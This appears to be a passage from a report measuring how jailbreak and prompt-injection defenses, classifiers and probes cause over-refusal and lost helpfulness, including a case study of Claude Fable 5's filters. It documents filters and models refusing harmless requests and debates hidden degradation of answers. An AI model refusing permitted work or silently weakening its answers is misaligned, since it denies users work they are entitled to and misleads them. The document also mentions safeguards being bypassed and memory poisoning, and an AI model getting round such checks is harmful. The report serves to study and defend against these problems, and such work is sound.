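Llama 2's accuracy fell from 31% to 2% with the tuned suffix and 3% with sample refusals. Most of its replies must have contained no answer that the grading program could accept, because a model that had only lost knowledge could still get about 25% right by guessing randomly among the four options.

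Llama 2 probably scored lower with sample refusals because it refused nearly everything. The tuned suffix hardly changed its refusals of the harmless-looking prompts, so its lower score with that defense is more likely due to wrongly formatted answers. Mai and colleagues marked any answer outside the required format as wrong, even if it named the correct option. They read Mistral v0.2's replies and found that this was why it scored only 18% with no defense. One of the retraining methods raised its score to 50%, mainly by making it follow the format more often.

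Whether a format failure matters depends on who or what receives the answer. A program built to read a single letter may be unable to use a correct explanation, but a nurse could read it. Grading every reply twice, once with the required format enforced and once for content alone, would show how much of the loss affects each kind of user.

GPT-4's accuracy rose under three of the defenses, from 77% to between 80% and 82%. Its reasoning was also 34% longer on average, and Mai and colleagues suggest that the added text encouraged it to think more carefully. The largest gain, five points, is about 28 questions, which is barely statistically significant if we treat the two runs as independent samples. The self-reminder produced this gain, but it also raised GPT-4's refusals from 9% to 22%.

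Averaged over the seven models, accuracy fell only from 51.3% to 51.1% with self-reminders, but refusals of harmless-looking prompts rose from 15% to 40%. Accuracy was measured on exam questions, which seldom sound dangerous and so give a cautious model little reason to refuse. The 25-point rise probably overstates the increase in unjustified refusals, because half the prompts were "controversial" and hedged answers counted as refusals.

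These results may understate how much SmoothLLM reduces helpfulness. Mai and colleagues used only two altered copies of each prompt, also sent the original to the model, and assessed the answers together. Answers to the original prompts could have hidden some of the loss.

The share of ordinary instructions that a perplexity filter flags also depends on its settings. Jain and colleagues' filter flagged an average of 6% of AlpacaEval's instructions, or 9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a set of harmful requests, whereas Mai and colleagues used a fixed perplexity of 1,000. The harmful requests were plain sentences, so Jain and colleagues' threshold was probably much stricter.

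### A newer comparison

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 defenses on two more recent open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B, using XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, counted partial refusals as refusals and scored answers to the safe prompts for relevance, quality and helpfulness. The table gives the share of safe prompts refused and the average of the three scores, out of 100.

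| Defense | Llama refusals | Llama answer score | Qwen refusals | Qwen answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 76.0 | 2.4% | 76.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 66.6 | 10.0% | 60.1 |
| Self-reminder | 22.0% | 75.3 | 4.8% | 81.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 33.2% | 47.0 | 18.8% | 48.3 |
| Erase-and-Check | 46.8% | 56.3 | 2.8% | 75.0 |
| JBShield | 87.6% | 32.2 | 39.6% | 56.2 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

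The totals limit the possible results of McNemar's test. On Llama, SmoothLLM raised the number of refusals from 20 to 25. Even if all the changes were new refusals, five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time, so the increase is not significant at the 5% level. The self-reminder raised refusals from 20 to 55. Even if it had also reversed all 20 original refusals, a split of 55 to 20 would be very unlikely to be chance. Paraphrasing added 63 refusals, which is even stronger evidence of an effect.

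Which defense seems more harmful depends on whether we measure refusals or answer scores. SmoothLLM added few refusals on Llama but lowered the answer score by 9 points, perhaps because the model received damaged text. The self-reminder added many refusals but hardly changed the score. The judge may have given credit for the useful parts of partial refusals, or the reminder may have improved the answers the model did give.

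The increase in refusals also depends on the main model. Erase-and-Check, which repeatedly deletes parts of a prompt and checks what is left, raised the refusal rate by 39 percentage points on Llama but by less than half a point on Qwen. Self-reminders raised it by 14 points on Llama 3.1, compared with 57 on Llama 3 in USEBench. The newer model may handle the reminder better, but the two studies also used different prompts and judges, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

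A defense's name is an equally poor guide to how it will treat safe prompts. JBShield refused 87.6% of the safe prompts here but flagged none of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts in the test by Min and colleagues. The prompts differ, but a gap that large suggests that the two groups also set up JBShield differently.

Prompt Guard and another defense, Robust Aligned, refused all 450 prompts, including the 250 safe ones. Both still have an overall accuracy of 44.44%, because 200 of the prompts were unsafe and Mia and colleagues count a refusal as correct for an unsafe prompt and incorrect for a safe one. Prompt Guard may have refused everything because it looks for instructions hidden in documents. If it checks the user's own prompt in the same way, almost any request could look like an attack.

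The defenses also differed in speed. On Llama, the average response time rose from 13.6 seconds to 41.5 with paraphrasing and 59.3 with SmoothLLM, but only to 14.7 with the self-reminder. With Prompt Guard, the average was 14.2 seconds, but the system wrote no answers. A fair comparison of speed would include only requests that the system answers.

### Agents that read documents

AgentDojo checks whether an agent completes tasks such as paying a bill, so it can directly measure how much a defense reduces the agent's helpfulness. Wang and colleagues ran its 97 tasks on GPT-4o with several defenses and no attacks.

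| Defense | What it does to the text the agent reads | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 81.4% |
| Repeated request | Repeats the user's request after the text | 82.5% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites the text without suspected attacks | 79.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around the text | 77.3% |
| PromptArmor | Asks GPT-4.1 to find attacks, then deletes them | 72.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Checks it with a detector | 71.1% |
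| DataSentinel | Checks it with a detector | 36.6% |

DataFilter, Wang and colleagues' own defense, is a small language model that reads the user's request and the document, then rewrites the document without any injected instructions. Rewriting can introduce new kinds of error. Early versions sometimes invented an ending for a truncated document or repeated text endlessly. The researchers trained the model on thousands of clean documents that it had to copy exactly, and on truncated ones that it had to leave unfinished. They also made it filter each field of structured data separately, because deleting text outside the fields could make a file unreadable to software.

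DataFilter uses the user's request to help decide what to keep. A preliminary version that did not see the request stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. One of the benchmark's emails, a to-do list, would lose most of its content.

With the final version, GPT-4o completed 77 tasks, compared with 79 without it, a difference that random variation could easily produce. DataSentinel's loss is far too large to explain that way. Oddly, though, the agent with DataSentinel completed more tasks when attacks were present (between 42% and 63%) than when there were none. The attack tests repeat the tasks in many combinations, so they may give more weight to easier tasks. Something may also have gone wrong in the set-up.

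The choice of task can hide nearly all of a defense's harm to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues also tested the detectors on AlpacaEval2, where a judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to the reference model's 54.0% of the time with no defense and 53.6% with DataSentinel. Most of these tasks gave DataSentinel nothing to inspect, because only 208 of the 805 instructions come with any accompanying text. On AgentDojo, DataSentinel lowered performance by 45 points.

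Live tests can also give different results from estimates based only on false alarms. In Liu's replay of the AgentDojo tasks, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the harmless tool outputs, enough to block 2 of the 97 tasks. In the live test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o completed ten fewer tasks with the same detector than without it. A live agent may take different steps and read text that wasn't in Liu's replay, though some of the difference may be due to chance.

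For PIGuard, by contrast, Liu's replay suggested that the filter would block about 60% of tasks, but the measured loss was smaller. When *AutoDojo* (2026) tested it on a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent lost about 39% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The results may differ because the two tests cover different tasks, or because an agent can sometimes finish a task without the text that a filter withholds.

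Some defenses help agents complete tasks even when there is no attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for AgentDojo's built-in defenses on 76 tasks. Repeating the user's request raised completion from 67.1% to 82.9%, while a detector lowered it to 42.1%. In the test by Wang and colleagues, repeating the request helped the agent complete only one more task. With the request repeated, the agent completed about 83% of tasks in both tests, so the reminder may mainly help agents that would otherwise lose track of the request.

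Detectors can also avoid large losses. Liu found that a recent detector from Horizon-Labs flagged no harmless AgentDojo outputs and would have blocked 1.6% of tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Horizon-Labs had trained the detector on the kind of text that agents read. The older ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 80% of the τ-bench tasks, although it flagged only about 1% of ordinary emails.

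### Filters on an agent's memory

Some agents save facts from past conversations and retrieve them later. An attacker may try to plant false memories, so developers filter what the agent stores or retrieves. Bhowmik tested four such defenses on five long conversations with no attacks in them. Bhowmik asked the agent 255 questions about the conversations. The text contained answers to 200 of them, and for the other 55 the correct response was to say that the answer wasn't there. Bhowmik ran every condition three times and used the majority result for each question. The table gives the change in accuracy on the 200 answerable questions.

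| Defense | Harmless items removed | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block messages with known attack phrases | None | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Block messages from unverified sources | None | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Ask a model whether each message is suspicious | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Ask a model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
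| All four together | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

None of the defenses detectably reduced accuracy. With the retrieved-memory filter, 4 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8, so a small loss is still possible.

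The 4.7-point gains are not good evidence that filtering helps. Blocking one message changes which memories the agent saves afterwards, so the defended and undefended agents answer from different sets of memories. Neither gain was significant under McNemar's test.

Using all four defenses together added about as many tokens as the two model-based ones did separately, and affected accuracy no more than the suspicious-message check alone. But the filters blocked only three messages per run across the five conversations, and they might affect one another more in conversations that trigger them often.

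Much of the retrieved-memory filter's effect does not show up in accuracy. The filter withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. To check whether the deletions were justified, Bhowmik had an outside annotator examine 50 of them without seeing how the agent had answered. The annotator was unsure about four, which Bhowmik then decided. The content of the memory justified only 2 of the 50 deletions. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, but a correct answer turned wrong in only 3 of those cases.

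The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so it could often answer without one of them. Many AgentDojo tasks have no such backup, because each step may depend on the one before. In one task, the user wants the agent to update a password and then pay a bill. If the system stops at PIGuard's false alarm over "Password updated.", the bill goes unpaid. Deleting an account number or an amount from the bill would also prevent the payment.

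A deletion that doesn't affect one task can ruin another. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to copy the chocolate chip cookie ingredients from a recipe file. DataFilter removed cooking steps from the spaghetti carbonara recipe in the same file, including "Quickly pour in the eggs", apparently because they resembled commands. The cookie ingredients stayed intact, but an agent asked for the carbonara recipe would have returned it with steps missing.

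## Developers' measurements on real traffic

The experiments in the last section used tasks that researchers chose, so the results depend on how closely those tasks resemble what people really ask. A company that runs a chatbot can avoid this problem by testing a filter on its own users' requests.

### Replay and shadow deployment

Developers can replay a random sample of past conversations through the system with and without the filter, then compare the refusals. They can try many thresholds on the same sample without affecting any users. But a replay doesn't show how users would have reacted to the filter. If the filter had blocked a user's second message, the user might have reworded it or left, and the rest of the conversation would not have happened as recorded.

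The other method is shadow deployment. The filter scores live requests and records which ones it would have blocked, but every user still gets the usual answer. This tests the filter on current traffic, and usually on much more of it than the first method does. The developer can also check whether the model itself refused the flagged requests, and so work out how much helpfulness the filter would remove beyond the model's own refusals.

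*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a small example from a running AI agent system. A checker looked for repeated boilerplate, a sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten of the system's sources, an error that would have recurred daily. The researchers corrected the rule the same day, and the checker then flagged nothing for 26 days. This is a short test, because a checker that raised a false alarm on one day in nine would still have about a 5% chance of passing it.

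Neither method shows how people respond to a refusal, because nobody receives one.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known replay comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it, so the results cover both an input filter and an output check.

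Their prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers attacked it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Better training methods reduced this to about 1.74%.

The figure people usually quote, a 0.38 percentage point increase in the refusal rate, comes from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues measured it by replaying 5,000 random conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts blocked rose from 14% to 95%.

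The rise of 0.38 points amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic's web summary of the research describes it as not statistically significant, but this is probably because of the test used. The published error bars treat the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples, although both systems received the same conversations. Under McNemar's test, which accounts for this, a net rise of 19 would not be significant only if at least 95 conversations had changed, such as 57 that became refusals and 38 that became answers. A filter that can only block cannot turn refusals into answers, so any changes of that kind would have to come from random variation in the model's replies. The added refusals are therefore probably real, though their exact number is uncertain.

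The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of computation. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from Anthropic's prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The input classifier has to process all of the input. A few very long documents may account for much of the average input length.

### Why one filter gives such different figures

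Sharma and colleagues also ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on three sets of chemistry questions.

| Requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a standard exam | 1.50% flagged |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% flagged |

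Each row uses the same classifiers and thresholds, but the requests differ in how closely they resemble the forbidden content. Most Claude.ai conversations have nothing to do with chemistry and score far below the threshold. Graduate-level questions about synthesizing compounds share much of their vocabulary with requests about weapons, so many of them score above the threshold.

The rate for all traffic is an average of the rates for each kind of request, weighted by how common each kind is, so the 0.38-point rise is compatible with a small group of chemists having about one question in four blocked. If 1% of conversations resembled GPQA chemistry, they would add about 0.26 points, or two-thirds of the rise. They could not make up much more than 1.5% of traffic, because they would then account for more than the whole rise.

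The WildChat result is closer to ordinary use than results on exam questions, which are an imperfect guide to what chemists ask a chatbot. Claude refused 3.6% of those 1,000 conversations on its own, and adding the classifiers raised the total to about 7%. Some of the extra blocks may have been correct, since a language model selected the conversations for being about chemistry, not for being harmless.

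The limits the team used to choose the thresholds allowed this unevenness because none applied specifically to expert chemistry. The team looked for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while limiting false alarms on two public datasets, WildChat and OR-Bench. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and the false positive rate on single-turn WildChat requests could not exceed 5%.

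Larger classifiers may reduce the problem. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes, each set to catch 20% of attacks, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. The researchers concluded that the smaller classifiers lacked the knowledge to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry. But the comparison doesn't show how much size would help a filter that has to stop nearly every attack, and a larger classifier costs more to run on every request.

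A second explanation is that a filter can give too much weight to a few passages. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that score a conversation as it unfolds. The earlier training method gave most weight to the highest-scoring passages, so one technical term could decide the result, even though the training data included plenty of harmless science. He and colleagues instead averaged the eight highest-scoring windows of text and penalized isolated spikes in harmless conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, their probes caught about 36% more harmful conversations than earlier probes of the same kind. The method has yet to be shown to work at the much lower false positive rates that a chatbot needs.

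Developers may also deliberately accept more false alarms in some fields. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, designed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their data included user traffic from which Google had removed personal information. When choosing a threshold, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, because they considered occasional errors on the latter acceptable. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.71% of harmless security questions and 11.48% of harmless security conversations with several turns. The last figure is rough because that set probably contains only 61 conversations (all its published rates are multiples of 1/61), which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%.

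### The two-stage successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues aimed to reduce both refusals and computation. During development, they adopted a stricter limit on false alarms, setting each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

Calibrating on WildChat lets a developer set the approximate refusal rate before deploying the filter. It also makes comparisons fairer, because a classifier can't appear to catch more attacks just by flagging more of everything. But WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, and Claude's users may ask for different things. Classifiers with the same average rate can also make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers at the same 0.1% setting and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, though they don't report how many more.

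The next design merged the input and output checks into an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with its prompt. This caught attacks that look innocent when the prompt and answer are read separately, but it needed 50% more computation than the older design.

To save computation, the team split the work into two stages. A small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the decision. The final system uses a probe as the first stage, which passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the probe's score with the second classifier's, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

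From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the system flagged about 50 (0.05%). If the probe had refused every query it escalated, about 110 times as many queries would have failed. Escalating a harmless query uses some extra computation and may cause a slight delay, but the user still gets the answer. The first stage can therefore use little computation and escalate many harmless queries, provided that the second stage is accurate. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra computation at about 1%.

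The second stage can't correct every mistake. The probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final score, so if it gives the nurse's toxicology leaflet a high harm score, the second classifier has to give the leaflet a very low one to outweigh the probe.

The team also rebuilt the older design with the stricter calibration and measured it on live traffic. The results in their table do not seem to support the 87% drop in refusals suggested by comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%.

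| System | Live traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Attack attempts | Computation, relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two stages, without probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 28% |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The final system refused about a third less often than the rebuilt version and slightly more often than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage is that it needs much less computation. The systems guarded different models, so small differences in refusals mean little. There were also too few serious attacks, those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, to rank the newer designs reliably.

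Most of the fall from 0.38% was therefore already present in the rebuilt older design. The stricter threshold probably explains part of it. The measurements also differ, because the 2025 figure is a rise in refusals across conversations and the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If each conversation contained eight queries and errors were independent, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect 0.4% of conversations, about the same as the older figure.

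### PGuard and public conversations

*PGuard* reports much higher rates. Its six versions flagged between 3.69% and 5.05% of text queries in what the paper calls real-world benign traffic. Each figure is a simple average of results on two public datasets, not a measurement from a live service. The versions flagged 0.24% to 0.56% of queries in Alpaca and 7.04% to 9.55% in WildChat.

The team chose to weight the two datasets equally, which strongly affects the result. The version that averaged 3.69% flagged 0.31% of Alpaca requests and 7.07% of WildChat requests. If nine in ten requests resembled WildChat and the rest resembled Alpaca, it would flag about 6.4%. Alpaca's plain instructions are a poor substitute for user traffic, and the paper describes no check that the selected WildChat requests were harmless.

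PGuard also covers much more than weapons. Its 29 categories include insults, defamation, privacy, and risky financial, legal and medical advice, which are more common in everyday conversation than chemical weapons. PGuard's rate is about 70 times that of Anthropic's final system, but the two systems do different tasks, so the ratio doesn't measure how many more mistakes PGuard would make at the same task. The breadth still matters for the nurse, because a question about doses could come close to the medical category.

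PGuard's results also support escalation. When the team checked answers to Alpaca's instructions, PGuard alone flagged 0.215% of them. After a second model reviewed the flagged answers, the system blocked only 16, or 0.056% of all answers. The review cleared about three-quarters of the flagged answers, but it could not catch any harmful answer that PGuard had missed.

### What a single rate can hide

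A rate per request is a poor measure of how many people a filter affects. Suppose a service has 20,000 users who send a million requests in 100,000 sessions, and the filter flags 500 of the requests.

| How the flags fall | Requests flagged | Sessions affected | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag for each of 500 users | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25 flags for each of 20 users, over five sessions each | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

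In the first case, 500 people are slightly annoyed, while in the second, 20 people may find the service useless for their work. Reporting only the share of users affected would make the second case look better, so developers also need to publish how often those users are flagged. The choice of unit also matters for Claude Fable 5's fallback rates, which the next section covers.

For AI agents, the share of failed tasks matters too, because the risk of a false alarm builds up over a task's many requests.

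Flag rates also include correct flags. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.38-point rise as refusals of harmless queries, but Sharma and colleagues do not report reading the 19 conversations to confirm this. Cunningham and colleagues also do not say how many of the shadow flags were mistakes. Most probably were, because harmful requests about weapons are so rare (see the section on probability theory). If so, the flag rate is a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate. It is a worse estimate for a filter like PGuard, which looks for common kinds of misconduct. For either kind of filter, having people review a random sample of flags would show what share are mistakes.

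A filter can also change its own traffic by driving users away. Suppose toxicologists send 1,000 of a service's million monthly requests and the filter blocks 260 of them (26%). If half of the toxicologists give up and other users take their place, the filter will block only about 130 toxicology requests the next month. Its overall block rate will fall although the filter has not improved. Shadow deployment avoids this effect only if users have not already encountered a similar filter. Comparing the mix of subjects before and after a filter's launch could reveal the loss of users, if the developer kept the earlier records.

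Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic can't publish its users' conversations without exposing private information, and it has not released the classifiers. Outsiders can check even less of *SIRF* (2026), a paper on an industrial filter that reviews another model's flags. *SIRF* reports that the review released a number of good cases equal to 20% of the first model's false positives. But it withholds the traffic volume, exact thresholds and confidence intervals, citing compliance, so readers can't tell how many people benefited or how certain the result is. The PGuard team used public datasets and plans to release its models, so others should be able to repeat its test, but that test does not measure live traffic.

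Developers could also publish counts of flagged requests, sessions and users, broken down by broad subject, without releasing any conversations. These counts would show whether the errors behind a rate of 0.05% are spread across all users or concentrated in a few professions.

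## What outside testers found when Claude Fable 5 was filtered

Outsiders can't replay a company's traffic, but they can send test questions to its model and record the responses. Several testing organizations did this with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with unusually broad filters. They had to decide how to score questions that the filters kept the model from answering.

### Visible fallback and hidden limits

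On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the app notified the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers using the API, the interface for other companies' software, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

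Anthropic's early data showed fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged, because it is measured per session and Fable 5's filters covered many more subjects. If a session had 20 queries and flags were independent, flagging about 0.26% of queries would affect 5% of sessions.

The 5% is also not a false positive rate, because Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It wanted to release the model quickly and had not yet trained a precise biology classifier. In June, the nurse's question about an overdose would probably have gone to Opus 4.8 too, and the filter would have been working as planned.

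Anthropic first planned hidden limits on requests about developing frontier AI models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which lists three possible methods: prompt modification, steering vectors (which shift the model's activations as it works) and a light form of retraining. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

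Together, those two estimates imply that the limits heavily affect a few customers. The limits would affect about 30% of these organizations' requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

Anthropic abandoned the plan on June 11, two days after the launch, and said that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained its original choice in a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Attackers who see a notice after every flag can keep rewording a request until the notices stop, so a visible filter has to catch the reworded versions too, and it flags more harmless requests as a result. A hidden filter can be narrower because attackers learn less from it. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible version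 would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

The reasoning is sound up to a point, but an attacker who doesn't see the notice can still run the model's code and check whether it works.

The critics' main objection was that honest users would lose information too. Ready (2026), a developer who trains small models for a travel app, raised it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If Claude gave bad advice on that work, Ready could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect. Ready also doubted that frontier AI research could be clearly separated from ordinary product development, since many software companies now train their own models.

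How much this matters depends on how close a user's requests are to that line. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers are poor and every limited answer is poor. If 0.03% of a user's requests are limited, a poor answer has about a 0.6% chance of being a limited one. In an organization where 30% of requests are limited, the chance is about 90%. Most users would have had little reason to worry, but nobody outside Anthropic could know whether they were among them.

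Nathan Lambert made a related complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones, but considered a model misaligned if it becomes less capable without notice. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model. Anthropic made that change two days later.

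Hidden limits would also have been a problem for testers, because their benchmark scores would have included unmarked weakened answers. With visible fallback, testers can at least find out which answers came from the other model.

### Two scores for one model

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the API, they could either count a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try the question.

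Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, used both, and the two methods gave very different results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Opus 4.8's answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second by the first method and 94th by the second. Both scores are accurate, but for different users. The higher one applies to people using Anthropic's app, and the lower one to developers who have not set up fallback.

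The gap between the scores has a simple meaning:

score with fallback − score without it = share of questions refused × fallback model's accuracy on them

On GPQA Diamond the gap is 37.6 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It got 55.56% right, so it can't have refused more than 44.4%. For this test, the two scores give a fairly good estimate of the refusal rate.

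The gap of 0.22 points on the Vals Index could mean that Fable 5 refused almost nothing, or that it refused many tasks and Opus 4.8 failed most of them. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but the first is more likely, because Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that fallback mainly affected four benchmarks: GPQA, two other broad academic tests, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks.

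Neither score shows how much the filters reduce performance, because outsiders could not test Mythos 5, the version of the model without these filters. But no model can score above 100%, so the filters lowered an app user's score on GPQA Diamond by at most 6.8 points. That limit is low because Opus 4.8 is also very good at these questions, and a harder test would leave more room for a loss.

Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks for AI agents, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. In many cases, the filter flagged a science task as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 working alone. The pass rate on tasks that the filter diverted was 17.6%.

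A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggests that the diverted tasks were about as hard as the rest. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and 24.0% of all tasks. If the diverted tasks were also about as hard as the rest for Fable 5, the filters lowered its pass rate on them by roughly five points.

The published totals are slightly inconsistent. If the filter had diverted 35% of the tasks, the two pass rates would average 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0% overall. They may have weighted the tasks or defined a refusal differently for the two calculations. The one-point discrepancy matters when one model leads another by only two points.

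Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only blended scores. It tested Fable 5 before the launch and recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 ranked first on the index with 64.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the component tests, Fable 5 refused 9% of questions and scored 53%, a record at the time. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered that score by at most nine points, and by four or five if Opus 4.8 answered about half of those questions correctly.

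The extreme case is ProgramBench, a coding benchmark on which The Batch's chart puts the fallback rate at 100%. According to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, Fable 5 still led the ranking, but Opus 4.8 earned the entire score because it answered every question. Counting refusals as failures would have made the score zero, and neither score measures Fable 5's ability.

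The safeguards also prevented one test. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps part of its reasoning test secret, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms.

### Mistakes and deliberate blocks

All these tests measure how often the filter intervened, but not whether Anthropic intended it to. Anthropic explained its intentions in July, after an interruption in service. On June 12, the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then suspended both models.

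Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The post gives no figure for this increase. The June scores for coding were measured with the filter that Anthropic replaced.

The same post describes a "safety margin". A classifier that flags only clearly dangerous requests will miss some well-disguised ones, so Anthropic also makes it flag requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A day or so later, it published a list of cybersecurity uses in four categories.

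| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by attacking it, writing exploits | Block until it can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying how malware works | Allow |

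A security consultant with a client's written permission can do harmless work in any of the last three categories. If the filter blocks a debugging question, that is a mistake a better classifier could fix. But Anthropic wants the filter to block attacks on a client's network, even authorized ones. Better accuracy wouldn't help the consultant with those requests, because their text looks the same whether or not the client has agreed. The consultant would need a way to prove who is asking, such as the trusted access programs that Anthropic has begun to set up.

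Low-risk dual-use requests are harder to classify. Anthropic accepts that they are of little concern but deliberately blocks many of them to avoid missing more dangerous ones. To the user, these blocks are false positives. There is some evidence that the caution worked. In a test by one of Anthropic's partners, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner disguised them with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

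Benchmarks rarely make these distinctions. The ProgramBench result may mostly reflect mistakes, since BestHub reports that the filter also blocked legitimate exercises in working out what a compiled program does. Anthropic lists taking malware apart, a riskier use of the same skill, as benign. Most of the refusals on GPQA Diamond were probably deliberate, because Anthropic had chosen to divert nearly all biology and chemistry requests. The 37.6-point gap is a real loss for a developer without fallback, but it is a poor measure of the classifier's accuracy.

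### The August biology update

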